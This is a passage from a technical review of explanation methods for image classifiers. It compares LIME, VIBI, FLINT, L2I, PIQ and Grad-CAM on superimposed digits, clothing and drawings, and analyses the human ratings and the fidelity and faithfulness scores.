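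LIME's coefficients shrink when the segmentation splits a decisive shape into more superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on an MNIST digit with an artificial detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a chosen shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when all $p$ are on, and each receives a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. (Garreau and Mardaoui give $1/2^p$ in describing the experiment, but their general formula yields twice that. With a single superpixel the coefficient has to be 1, since the output is 1 when that superpixel is on and 0 when it is off.) A shape in one piece gets a coefficient of 1, while the same shape in five pieces gets about 0.06 per piece. Weak coefficients can therefore mean that the segmentation split the decisive digit.

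### VIBI: selecting a few patches

LIME fits a new model for every image, whereas VIBI trains a network once to pick out important patches and then explains each image in a single pass. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, train this network, the explainer, together with a second one, the approximator. The explainer assigns each patch a probability of selection, and the method keeps $k$ patches and blanks out the rest. The approximator receives only the kept patches and has to reproduce the classifier's output.

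If $z$ is the pattern of selected patches, the kept part of the image is $t = x \odot z$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training aims to maximise

$$I(t, y) - \lambda\, I(x, t),$$

where $y$ is the classifier's output and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards patches from which the approximator can recover the classifier's answer. The second penalises patches that retain a lot of information about the image. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck, and $\lambda$ sets how narrow it is.

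Neither term can be calculated exactly, so Bang and colleagues replace the first with the log-probability that the approximator assigns to the classifier's answer, and the second with a measure of how far the selection probabilities depart from a fixed reference distribution. Choosing exactly $k$ patches is a discrete step that gradient-based training can't handle, so during training they use a softened version in which unselected patches keep small non-zero values.

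This softening lets some information reach the approximator through patches that the explanation does not show. On MNIST, Bang and colleagues used patches of 4×4 pixels and kept four of the 49, about 8% of the image. The approximator matched the classifier on 94.8% of test images with the softened selection, but on only 77.5% when the unselected patches were exactly zero. The compression term seems to reduce this drop. An earlier method, L2X, which amounts to VIBI with $\lambda = 0$, reached 95.3% with the softened selection and 65.0% with the strict one.

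VIBI's 4×4-pixel patches are a reasonable size for digits because they are about as wide as a stroke. But where strokes from the two components cross, a patch contains ink from both, and VIBI keeps or blanks the whole patch. When limited to four patches, VIBI also can't cover a complete digit, so a faithful explanation can still look like scattered fragments.

VIBI is also the only one of the six that doesn't need the classifier after training. Its explainer takes only the image as input, and the classifier influences it only through the outputs it learned from. Given a mixture of a 0 and a 7, a trained explainer therefore selects the same patches whether the classifier answers 0 or 7. This matters little on clean digits, where the image nearly always determines the answer. But on a balanced mixture, the answer may depend on small details of the classifier that the explainer never learned,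 because it trained only on clean images. Paissan and colleagues ran VIBI from a public code repository and don't report the patch size or the number of patches.

### FLINT: learned attributes

FLINT and L2I, which come from overlapping teams, use the classifier's internal features. Each method passes these features to a small second model whose prediction is a weighted sum of a limited number of parts. It then explains the answer by showing the parts that contributed most.

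In FLINT the parts are attributes. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* defines an attribute as a function that takes the outputs of chosen hidden layers and returns a non-negative number, its activation. The experiments used 25 attributes for digits, 25 for clothing and 24 for drawings. If $q_j(x)$ is the activation of attribute $j$ and $v_{j,c}$ its weight for class $c$, the second model's score for the class is $\sum_j v_{j,c}\, q_j(x)$. The relevance of an attribute to the predicted class $\hat c$ is its contribution to that sum, divided by the largest contribution in absolute value:

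$$r_j = \frac{q_j(x)\, v_{j,\hat c}}{\max_i |q_i(x)\, v_{i,\hat c}|}.$$

An explanation consists of the attributes whose relevance exceeds a threshold.

Several training goals shape the attributes. The second model's prediction should match the classifier's, and a decoder network should be able to rebuild the input from the activations. Few attributes should be active for any one image, but different images should activate different ones, so that the model uses the whole set.

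An attribute's activation is only a number, so FLINT generates an image to show what the attribute represents. An optimiser starts from a faint copy of the input and adjusts the pixels to make the attribute as active as possible, subject to penalties that include one for noise. The resulting image can contain strokes that were not in the input. When the input is a mixture, the faint copy contains both components, so traces of the wrong one may remain in the image even if the attribute is unrelated to it.

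Some attributes are easy to recognise, such as two that matter for the digit 1 and respond to vertical and diagonal strokes. Others are shared by several classes. For example, one attribute for the drawings corresponds to a dog's ears and mouth but also to a lion's mane. In a mixture of a dog and a lion, high relevance for this attribute would be weak evidence of which drawing was decisive.

The relevance formula describes the second model, so it explains the classifier only as far as the two agree. On clean test images, the two models predicted the same class for 98.7% of digits, 91.5% of clothing items and 90.8% of drawings, but they may well agree less often on mixtures. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* acknowledges that complete faithfulness isn't guaranteed, because the models differ in the final part, although they share their hidden layers.

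Those figures are for the main version of FLINT, which trains the classifier and the explainer together. A post-hoc version leaves an existing classifier unchanged. Paissan and colleagues list FLINT among post-hoc methods and used its original code, but they don't specify which version. Joint training would have produced a different classifier from the one the other methods explained.

### L2I: a fixed dictionary

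In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) designed L2I for sound. They wanted explanations that people could listen to. If a network reported an alarm in a recording that also contained a barking dog, for example, the explanation should be the sound of the alarm without the dog. They replaced FLINT's learned attributes with a dictionary of templates that they computed in advance and kept fixed.

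The dictionary comes from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a technique that approximates every training example as a sum of shared templates:

$$x \approx \sum_k h_k\, d_k, \qquad h_k \ge 0,\; d_k \ge 0.$$

Here $d_k$ is a template and $h_k$ is the amount of it in the example. Templates and amounts cannot be negative, so templates can only add to one another and tend to represent parts of the examples. For sound, each template is a set of frequencies and each amount varies over time.

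With the dictionary fixed, Parekh and colleagues train a network to predict the amounts from the classifier's hidden layers. The training loss has three parts. The first penalises differences between the classifier's output and that of a small linear model applied to the amounts. The second penalises errors in rebuilding the input from the templates. The third encourages most amounts to be zero.

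To explain a prediction, L2I first condenses the amounts of each template into a single number $z_k$, a weighted sum over time. It then computes

$$r_k = \frac{z_k\,\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l |z_l\,\theta_{c,l}|},$$

where $\theta_{c,k}$ is the linear model's weight for template $k$ and class $c$, and keeps the templates with $r_k$ above a threshold. If three templates contribute 1.8, 0.6 and −0.9 to the class score, their relevances are 1, 0.33 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0.2 keeps the first two.

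Dividing by the largest contribution makes the scale relative, as it does in FLINT. Contributions of 0.018, 0.006 and −0.009 would give the same relevances. A mixture that barely supports the predicted class can therefore produce an explanation as definite as one for a clean digit.

The last step, soft masking, multiplies the input by the share of the reconstruction that comes from the kept templates. In an image, where two strokes cross, it would split a pixel's brightness between the kept and discarded templates. If the kept templates account for 60% of the reconstructed brightness there, the explanation keeps 60% of the pixel's brightness. This split reflects how the templates fit the image rather than how the classifier used the pixel.

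Paissan and colleagues wrote their own image version of L2I, with a dictionary of 100 templates, each as large as the input. They replaced the sum over time with pooling over image positions and kept the linear layer that determines relevance. This version can therefore only include or exclude whole templates.

In principle, this additive design suits mixtures. If the templates can rebuild a 0 and a 7 separately, they can also rebuild any weighted sum of the two by adding the template amounts in the same proportions. But L2I gets these amounts from a network that takes the classifier's features as input and was trained on clean images. Its output for a mixture may not be the weighted sum of its outputs for the components. Digits also share templates, since the same curve can help build both a 0 and a 6.

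Parekh and colleagues also distinguish explanation from source separation, the task of recovering a complete sound from a mixture. A classifier may rely on only the most informative parts of an object, so they expect a good explanation to contain those parts but not necessarily the whole object. By that standard, an explanation for a digit in a superimposed image could be correct even if it showed only half of the digit.

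### PIQ: rebuilding the input from class-specific codes

Paissan and colleagues objected that FLINT and L2I depend heavily on their relevance estimates, which come from an auxiliary classifier. PIQ has no relevance score. It encodes the features with a limited vocabulary that belongs to the predicted class, then draws the explanation from the result. For the 28×28 images it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier, and note the predicted class $\hat c$ and the 4×4 grid of features. Each position holds a vector of 128 numbers.
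2. Pass the grid through an adapter, a single convolutional layer that transforms the vectors but leaves the size of the grid unchanged.
3. Replace the vector at each position with the nearest one from a codebook, a learned list of 256 vectors. Only the part of the codebook reserved for $\hat c$ is available.
4. Pass the 16 replacement vectors through a decoder, which enlarges the grid to 7×7, 14×14 and finally 28×28, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
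5. For digits and drawings, use this output as a mask and multiply the input by it. For clothing, present the output itself as the explanation.

Replacing each vector with an entry from a fixed list is called vector quantisation. If $h'_{ij}$ is the adapted vector at position $(i,j)$ and $e_k$ are the code vectors, PIQ selects

$$k_{ij} = \arg\min_{k \in K_{\hat c}} \lVert h'_{ij} - e_k \rVert,$$

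where $K_{\hat c}$ is the set of codes reserved for the predicted class. The 256 codes don't divide evenly among ten classes, so each class has 25 or 26. Subakan and Paissan (2023), in *Source code for speechbrain.lobes.models.PIQ*, the published code for the sound version, enforce the restriction by setting the distance to every other class's codes to infinity before selecting the smallest.

An example with two-number vectors shows the effect of the restriction. Let the adapted vector at one position be (0.2, 0.9). Suppose the codes for class 0 are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.5), and one of the codes for class 7 is (0, 1). The code for 7 is the closest, at a distance of 0.22. But if the classifier predicted 0, PIQ uses (0.6, 0.5), at a distance of 0.57, so it represents features that resemble a 7 with a code for 0.

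**The training loss.** The adapter, codebook and decoder learn together, while the classifier stays fixed. Paissan and colleagues took the loss from an earlier image-generating model, the vector-quantised autoencoder:

$$\mathcal{L} = d(m, x_{\text{target}}) + \lVert h' - \text{sg}(e)\rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}(h') - e\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the decoder's output $m$ is from a target mask. The other two measure the distance between the adapted vectors $h'$ and the selected codes $e$, so they always have the same value. The operation sg, short for stop-gradient, treats its contents as constant, so the second term moves the adapter's output towards the codes and the third moves the codes towards the adapter's output. The choice of nearest code changes abruptly and has no useful gradient, so Subakan and Paissan's implementation copies the decoder's gradient across that step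 to the adapter.

For digits and drawings, the target is the training image itself. Paissan and colleagues write the first term with the finished explanation in place of $m$, but they describe it as comparing masks. The term has to compare the mask itself with the image, which forces the decoder to draw the digit. If it compared the masked input with a clean image, a mask of ones everywhere would give a perfect result.

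No term in PIQ's loss involves the classifier's output, whereas VIBI, FLINT and L2I are all trained partly to reproduce the classifier's predictions. PIQ depends on the classifier only through the features it receives and the predicted class, which determines the codes it may use. A preliminary version for images with more than one label adds a term that runs the classifier on the explanations to keep explanations for different classes distinct, but the version that Paissan and colleagues tested on mixtures does not include it.

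PIQ also learns to draw the whole object. Even if a classifier tells a 7 from a 1 by the top bar alone, the training target is still the complete 7. Parekh and colleagues, by contrast, expect that an explanation may show only the distinguishing parts.

The source of the targets is more obvious in the photograph version. Paissan and colleagues obtained the target masks from Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, so the features the classifier used to recognise the objects had no part in producing the outlines. Segment Anything worked poorly with specific class names, so the team requested broader categories, and both "indigo bunting" and "oystercatcher" became "bird". Some targets were wrong. The masks they show for "paddle" contain no paddle, and one for "bathing cap" includes parts of the body.

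PIQ's clean training images never contain a second object to remove, so its ability to separate two superimposed digits has to come from the restricted codebook. Paissan and colleagues argue that the codes act as a bottleneck, so the decoder can rebuild only what is relevant to the predicted class. The bottleneck is narrow, since with about 26 options at each of 16 positions, the codes can carry at most 75 bits of information about an image once the class is known, while the original features consist of 2,048 numbers. The codes for 0 were also trained almost entirely on images of zeros, so the decoder has had little training in drawing the diagonal of a 7 from them.

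The same design explains why PIQ's output looks much sharper than Grad-CAM's. PIQ works from the 4×4 grid, so its spatial information is no finer than that of a Grad-CAM map from the same layer or the one before it. Grad-CAM enlarges the grid and shows blocks, while PIQ's decoder fills in thin, continuous strokes because it learned what they look like from thousands of clean images. The decoder could draw a recognisable 0 whether or not the classifier had relied on the whole ring.

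## What the methods highlighted and how people rated it

Paissan and colleagues arranged their mixtures in four-by-four grids and printed each method's explanations beside them, with the highlighted parts in red. In the first version of the preprint, they compared PIQ with LIME, VIBI, L2I and FLINT. Their revision of 27 May 2023 added Grad-CAM and a test on photographs.

On the paired digits, PIQ's explanations looked like single handwritten digits and generally matched the classifier's answers. The other five methods failed in different ways, and most of these failures result from how the methods work. The researchers did not remove either picture to check whether the classifier's answer depended on it.

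### LIME returned the whole mixture

LIME mostly returned the superimposed image unchanged. Such an explanation contains both the right digit and the wrong one, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

The trouble starts with the superpixels. For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui derived the exact coefficient that LIME gives each superpixel. If LIME replaces hidden regions with black, the coefficient is the sum of the superpixel's pixel values, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for that pixel. In a mixture every pixel value has two parts, so the coefficient does too:

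$$\beta_j = w_1\sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u a_u + w_2\sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u b_u,$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$ and $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's weight for pixel $u$. Suppose the first sum is 3, the second is −1 and both mixing weights are 0.5. The coefficient is then 1, which is positive, so LIME can display the whole superpixel, including strokes of $b$ that lowered the score. Making more altered copies would not fix this, because LIME never hides the two sets of strokes separately.

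Small images probably make it worse. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels using a smoothing kernel of fixed width. The documentation in pydocs' *quickshift* gives a default width of 5 and notes that a larger width produces fewer regions. Five pixels is less than 2% of the width of the 299-pixel photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used, but 18% of the width of an MNIST digit. With a setting of that order, a 28×28 mixture may break into only a handful of regions. For photographs of 32×32 pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui cut the width to 1. (They say this gives wider superpixels, but according to the documentation it should give more and smaller ones.)

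LIME's consistency can depend heavily on how the image is divided into regions. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, which, like line drawings, are marks on a plain background. They compared how LIME ranked the regions of the same page in each run. The average correlation between runs was only 0.43 with quickshift, compared with 0.93 with boxes around the text and 0.98 with a plain 4×4 grid.

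They also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the classifier, by adding regions in LIME's order of importance and tracking the class score. The area under the score curve averaged 0.08 with quickshift, 0.59 with the grid and 0.76 with the text boxes.

Some of the gain in consistency may come from having fewer regions to rank. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with a grid and made the grid finer, the correlation between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Quickshift also beat the plain grid in the reverse test, which deletes regions in order of importance. The choice of regions therefore matters a great deal, but the options have no single ranking.

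A grid would not solve LIME's problem with superimposed digits, because strokes from both digits would still share cells. LIME would need regions that follow the component digits. A tester has both original images and could divide the ink into pixels that only $a$ covers, pixels that only $b$ covers and pixels that both cover. Three regions have eight on-off combinations, so the tester could run them all. If LIME still favoured the wrong digit, the segmentation could not be the cause. A success would provide little evidence about LIME in ordinary use, because the tester would have already separated the digits for it.

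*Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, warned of this kind of limit. For example, LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned images "retro" by switching superpixels on and off. The paper suggests measuring how well LIME's linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This check would have been useful here, because the fit can be poor even on clean images. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, which used other classifiers, LIME's linear model predicted the same class as the classifier for 95.6% of digits but only 67.3% of clothing items.

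### VIBI often drew a different digit

VIBI's explanations sometimes looked like digits, but often not the digit the classifier had predicted. VIBI's explainer never receives the classifier's prediction, so it has to infer which digit was predicted.

Even on clean images, VIBI's approximator doesn't always match the classifier's answer. In the same tests in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, the two agreed on 96.6% of digits, 88.4% of clothing items and 78.6% of drawings.

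Still, an explanation can be faithful even if it seems to show the wrong digit. VIBI shows selected patches, and part of one digit can look like another. For example, the right half of an 8 looks much like a 3. If the classifier answered 8 and relied mainly on that half, a faithful selection would look like a mistake to anyone comparing it with the predicted class.

### L2I did better, mostly on clothing

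Paissan and colleagues judged L2I's explanations generally better than VIBI's but less like real digits than PIQ's. Human raters also placed L2I well below PIQ, though they ranked it clearly second on images of clothing.

L2I's image-sized templates may explain why its results differed between clothing and digits. Handwritten strokes vary in slant, size and position, so a fixed template will rarely line up exactly with a given stroke. Garments suit whole-image templates better because they fill much of the frame and many have similar outlines. The study did not vary the templates, so this explanation is a guess based on the design.

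### Grad-CAM and FLINT didn't produce digits

Grad-CAM's maps rarely resembled a digit. With a grid of at most 8×8 cells, even a perfectly accurate map wouldn't look like one.

It would be fairer to judge Grad-CAM by whether its brightest cells lie over the right digit. That is hard to tell when both digits are in the middle of the frame, because so many cells cover ink from both. The visual comparison therefore reflects Grad-CAM's resolution more than whether it found the right evidence.

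FLINT's images sometimes contained the original digits, but Paissan and colleagues found them too hard to understand. Each image represents a feature, such as a diagonal stroke, drawn over faint traces of two overlapping digits, which makes it hard to read.

FLINT's images did better when people had more information. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* describes a survey in which 20 people looked at ten attributes learned from drawings. For each class that an attribute mattered for, they saw three training images that strongly activated it, the images FLINT generated for them, and a written description. They agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of the deliberately wrong ones.

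The team behind FLINT wrote the descriptions, so respondents only had to check a supplied interpretation. The survey also used clean images, so it doesn't show that FLINT would work on mixtures, but it suggests that an isolated FLINT image is a poor test of what the method can communicate.

### Why equal weights were hardest

Most methods failed to produce meaningful explanations for the equally weighted drawings. LIME's explanations were sometimes recognisable but showed viewers little they couldn't already see in the mixture. Paissan and colleagues report that PIQ's explanations still generally agreed with the classifier's decisions.

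Equal weights leave the classifier itself close to undecided. Let $g_a$ be the lead that clean picture $a$ gives its own class over the class of $b$, and let $g_b$ be the lead in the other direction for clean picture $b$. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the lead of $a$'s class in the mixture is

$$w\,g_a - (1-w)\,g_b.$$

With clean leads of 10 and 9, the lead is only 0.5 at equal weights but 4.3 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. VIBI, FLINT and L2I all use a second model that imitates the classifier. If that model's estimate of the lead is off by 1, it could favour the wrong drawing at equal weights but not at 0.7 and 0.3. A deep network won't follow this formula exactly, but its lead will often be narrow too when the two drawings are equally strong.

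The strokes also differ more from those the classifier was trained on. When the drawings are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the stronger one is closer to its usual brightness and the weaker one is closer to the black background. This difference in brightness also helps people tell which line belongs to which drawing.

The paired digits and clothing items were also mixed in equal weights, and PIQ did well on those, so equal weights alone can't explain its failures on drawings. The drawings must have been harder. Even without mixing, the classifier made more mistakes on drawings than on clothing or digits. People draw a frog or a cow in many different ways, with lines all over the frame, so PIQ's decoder had to learn a much less predictable shape than a 0 or a 7.

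### How people rated the explanations

Paissan and colleagues then asked people to score the explanations from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Participants first saw a sheet of 16 mixtures, then the explanations from each method in random order. There were 23 participants for digits, 16 for clothing, 22 for digits on clothing and 20 for drawings. The digits participants rated two sheets. PIQ also led in a similar study with sound mixtures.

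The table gives the mean rating and the standard deviation:

| Mixtures | PIQ | L2I | LIME | VIBI | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first sheet | 4.04 ± 0.48 | 2.40 ± 0.66 | 2.00 ± 1.34 | 1.77 ± 0.68 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Digits, second sheet | 3.95 ± 0.72 | 1.86 ± 0.56 | 2.13 ± 1.21 | 1.86 ± 0.71 | 1.04 ± 0.21 |
| Clothing | 4.87 ± 0.50 | 3.18 ± 0.91 | 1.37 ± 0.89 | 1.37 ± 0.50 | 1.12 ± 0.50 |
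| Digits on clothing | 4.78 ± 0.43 | 2.18 ± 0.96 | 3.23 ± 0.72 | 1.14 ± 0.47 | 1.09 ± 0.47 |
| Drawings, equal weights | 2.60 ± 1.67 | – | 2.35 ± 1.46 | – | – |
| Drawings, 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.55 ± 1.00 | – | 3.00 ± 1.38 | – | – |

The preprint doesn't label the ± values, but the clothing row shows what they are. Fifteen participants gave PIQ a 5 and one gave it a 3. Those votes have a mean of 4.875 and a standard deviation of 0.50, which matches the table. (FLINT's 0.47 for digits on clothing must be a misprint, because 22 whole-number ratings with a mean of 1.09 can only have a standard deviation of 0.29 or 0.43. Nothing depends on it.)

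A standard deviation describes how much individual ratings vary. The uncertainty in the mean, called the standard error, is smaller. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so PIQ's mean for clothing has a standard error of $0.50/\sqrt{16} = 0.125$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations for two methods and the $n$ participants' ratings of them are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the means is

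$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

This gives the following estimates for PIQ's lead over the method in second place:

| Mixtures | Second place | PIQ's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first sheet | L2I | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| Digits, second sheet | LIME | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Clothing | L2I | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| Digits on clothing | LIME | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| Drawings, equal weights | LIME | 0.25 | 0.50 |
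| Drawings, 0.7 and 0.3 | LIME | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. On the digit and clothing sheets, PIQ's lead is at least six standard errors, so participants clearly preferred it. On the drawings, its lead is too small to show a clear preference, at half a standard error with equal weights and about one and a half with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

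Because the same people rated both methods, the real standard error of the difference would be smaller than estimated if participants who gave PIQ a high score also tended to give LIME a high score. For the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation between the two sets of ratings would have to be above roughly 0.55 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which is possible, and above 0.95 with equal weights, which is very unlikely. The individual ratings would be enough to determine whether the lead is significant.

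People were also sharply divided over PIQ's equal-weight explanations. The mean score was 2.6, with a standard deviation of 1.67. If 20 people had spread their votes evenly across the five possible scores, the standard deviation would have been 1.45, so many votes must have been near the two ends of the scale.

When the weights changed from equal to 0.7 and 0.3, PIQ's mean rating rose by 0.95 and LIME's by 0.65. If the two sets of ratings were independent, these increases are just over two standard errors for PIQ and about one and a half for LIME. This is moderate evidence that unequal weights made PIQ's explanations look better to people, and weaker evidence for LIME.

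### What the ratings can't settle

These standard errors account for the choice of participants but not the choice of images. Each sheet contained only 16 mixtures, and another 16 might have produced different scores. The two digit sheets give some idea of how much scores can vary. L2I's mean fell from 2.40 on the first to 1.86 on the second, and that drop of 0.54 is about as large as PIQ's lead over LIME on the unequal drawings. PIQ's lead over LIME changed by only 0.22 between the digit sheets, so its large leads on digits and clothing are hard to attribute to a lucky choice of images.

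LIME's average rating was 3.23 for digits on clothing but only 1.37 for paired clothing. Paissan and colleagues note that LIME's explanations tended to resemble the input, and that people liked them more when one component dominated. A nearly unchanged mixture can look like a good explanation if the digit already stands out, so LIME could have received its middling score for digits on clothing while barely separating the two.

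Participants were asked about the quality of the explanations, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They may not always have known which class the classifier predicted. The digit sheets in the preprint show the predicted classes in the corner, but the predictions for paired clothing and drawings are in a separate table in the appendix. Someone who saw two overlapping garments and then a clean picture of a coat could rate how clear the coat was, but would need the predicted class to judge whether it was the right garment.

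PIQ had another advantage on paired clothing, where it shows the image its decoder generated instead of a masked input. That image contains no pixels copied from the mixture and can look like a clean garment even when the originals overlap badly. PIQ received its highest rating, 4.87, for this version.

The comparison was also incomplete. No one rated Grad-CAM on the mixtures, perhaps because Paissan and colleagues added it only in the revision. For drawings, they asked participants only about PIQ and LIME because these seemed to give the best results. That was a reasonable way to save participants' time, but it means the researchers chose by eye which methods people would rate on the hardest material.

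The results would be easier to interpret if participants had a task with right and wrong answers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 non-experts to decide whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar training images.

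One of the heatmaps served as a control. It came from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph and knows nothing about the classifier under test. On photographs from 1,000 classes, some of them altered to fool the classifier, the results were as follows:

| Help given to participants | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% |
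| Three similar training images | 76.1% |

The small difference between the two heatmaps was not statistically significant. A second attribution method, extremal perturbation, searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. It reached 73.9%, which was also not significantly better than the control. On photographs of dog breeds, it lowered accuracy to 56.7%, from 61.7% with confidence alone. The results from Nguyen and colleagues are evidence that a sensible-looking heatmap can help people no more than one that ignores the classifier, and can even mislead them.

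A study of mixtures could include a similar control, such as a program that extracts the brighter picture. Participants would guess the predicted class from either an explanation or the control's output. If they did equally well with both, their success would not show that they had learned anything about the classifier from the explanation. PIQ would need a further safeguard, because it receives the predicted class as an input and could reveal it without locating the evidence.

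### A guessing task on photographs

Paissan and colleagues did use a guessing task in their test on photographs, which were ordinary images rather than mixtures. They chose ten ImageNet classes, including ladybug, volleyball, steel drum and canoe, and adapted a larger network to recognise them. The network reached 88.2% accuracy. They then compared PIQ with Grad-CAM.

Participants gave PIQ an average rating of 3.63 and Grad-CAM 2.53. But when asked to name the class from the explanation, they were right for 86.1% of PIQ's explanations and 88.0% of Grad-CAM's, so PIQ's higher ratings did not come with higher accuracy. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is small, and without the number of answers it isn't strong evidence that Grad-CAM was better.

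PIQ did worst relative to Grad-CAM on "bathing cap" and "paddle", two classes for which Segment Anything had supplied poor target masks. A viewer is unlikely to name a paddle that the mask leaves out. Paissan and colleagues also note that PIQ removes more of the background, which makes the class harder to recognise. A viewer who saw water might still guess "paddle" even if the paddle itself were missing.

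This also makes the task a doubtful measure of explanation quality. A method can score higher by leaving more of the photograph visible, whether or not the classifier used the extra parts. A method that returned the entire photograph would probably score highest.

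## Scores from giving the explanation back to the classifier

The guessing test, in which people named photographs from their explanations, can also be run on the classifier. The tester gives it only the explanation and checks whether it still predicts the same class. This is quick enough to run on thousands of inputs, and the result doesn't depend on what people find recognisable. Other scores instead remove the explanation from the input and measure how much the classifier's output for that class falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the general names "sufficiency" for the first idea and "comprehensiveness" for the second.

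### Five scores

Let $x$ be the input, $\hat c$ its predicted class and $f_{\hat c}(x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to that class. Let $e$ be the explanation in the form of an image, usually the input multiplied by a mask. Each score averages one of these values over many inputs:

| Score | Value for one input | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-to-input | 1 if the predicted class for $e$ is also $\hat c$, otherwise 0 | Higher |
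| Faithfulness score | $f_{\hat c}(x) - f_{\hat c}(x - e)$ | Higher |
| Average increase | 1 if $f_{\hat c}(e) > f_{\hat c}(x)$, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Average drop | $\max(0,\, f_{\hat c}(x) - f_{\hat c}(e)) \,/\, f_{\hat c}(x)$ | Lower |
| Average gain | $\max(0,\, f_{\hat c}(e) - f_{\hat c}(x)) \,/\, (1 - f_{\hat c}(x))$ | Higher |

Paissan and colleagues introduced fidelity-to-input with PIQ and took the faithfulness score from the L2I paper. Despite its name, the faithfulness score is only one way to estimate faithfulness. Average increase and average drop come from *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), which refined Grad-CAM. If the classifier gives a class a score of 0.8 for the full image and 0.4 for the explanation alone, the drop is 50%. Average gain, added later, measures how much the score rises as a share of the largest possible rise.

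The earlier three-pixel example shows how the scores behave on a mixture. The mixture (0.7, 1.0, 0.3) scored 1.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. Converting the two scores to probabilities in the standard way gives A a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.1 + 0.1)}} = 0.77.$$

Four possible explanations of the answer "A" then get these results:

| Explanation | A's probability, explanation alone | A's probability, explanation removed | Same class | Faithfulness score | Drop | Gain |
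|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, $0.7a$ | 0.89 | 0.29 | Yes | 0.48 | 0% | 53% |
| First pixel only | 0.89 | 0.29 | Yes | 0.48 | 0% | 53% |
| Second picture, $0.3b$ | 0.29 | 0.89 | No | −0.12 | 62% | 0% |
| Whole mixture | 0.77 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.27 | 0% | 0% |

If a method returned the first picture as its explanation for one such mixture and the second picture for another, it would score 50% on fidelity, 0.18 on faithfulness, 50% on average increase, 31% on average drop and 26% on average gain.

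All five scores are better for the right picture than for the wrong one. Each score is the same for the first picture as for its first pixel alone, because the middle pixel affects neither class. Fidelity and average drop are also perfect for the whole mixture, which explains nothing. Average increase and average gain are not, because isolating the decisive picture removes the competing one and raises the classifier's confidence. These two scores are more informative on mixtures than on clean digits, which have no competing picture to remove.

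### The 2023 scores on clean images

Paissan and colleagues reported fidelity and the faithfulness score for five methods on clean test images, not on the mixtures that people rated. LIME is missing from both comparisons.

| Method | Fidelity, digits | Fidelity, clothing | Fidelity, drawings | Faithfulness score, digits | Faithfulness score, clothing | Faithfulness score, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
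| PIQ | 98.0% | 81.3% | 60.9% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| L2I | 96.6% | 68.3% | 26.0% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| VIBI | 73.9% | 42.4% | 26.4% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.9% | 22.9% | 11.3% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| FLINT | 10.9% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 0.36 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

With ten equally common classes, the classifier would repeat its original prediction about 10% of the time if the explanation were unrelated to the input. FLINT on digits and Grad-CAM on drawings score barely above that. PIQ scores highest throughout, although its lead over L2I on digits is small compared with L2I's variation of 2.7 points over three training runs. PIQ's lead on drawings is large, but the classifier still changed its answer for about four explanations in ten.

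Returning the unaltered image as the explanation would score 100% for fidelity, higher than any method in the table. It would probably also get the highest faithfulness score for digits. Subtracting the whole image leaves a black square, for which the ten class probabilities add up to 1, so the originally predicted class would have an average probability of 0.1 if the digits are equally common. If the classifier is nearly certain about most clean digits, the faithfulness score would be close to 0.9, compared with 0.59 for PIQ. PIQ probably scores lower because its mask is below 1 in places, so subtracting its explanation leaves a faint digit that the classifier can still recognize.

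LIME's habit of returning the whole input would thus have earned it excellent marks here.

FLINT's low fidelity is not surprising, because its explanation is a picture of a single feature, and there is little reason to expect the classifier to recognise that as a digit. The high agreement reported in FLINT's own paper is between two models' predictions and is measured without passing the explanation through the classifier. Subtracting FLINT's image still lowered the class probability by 0.36, almost as much as subtracting VIBI's patches, but a large fall can simply mean that the subtraction damaged the input.

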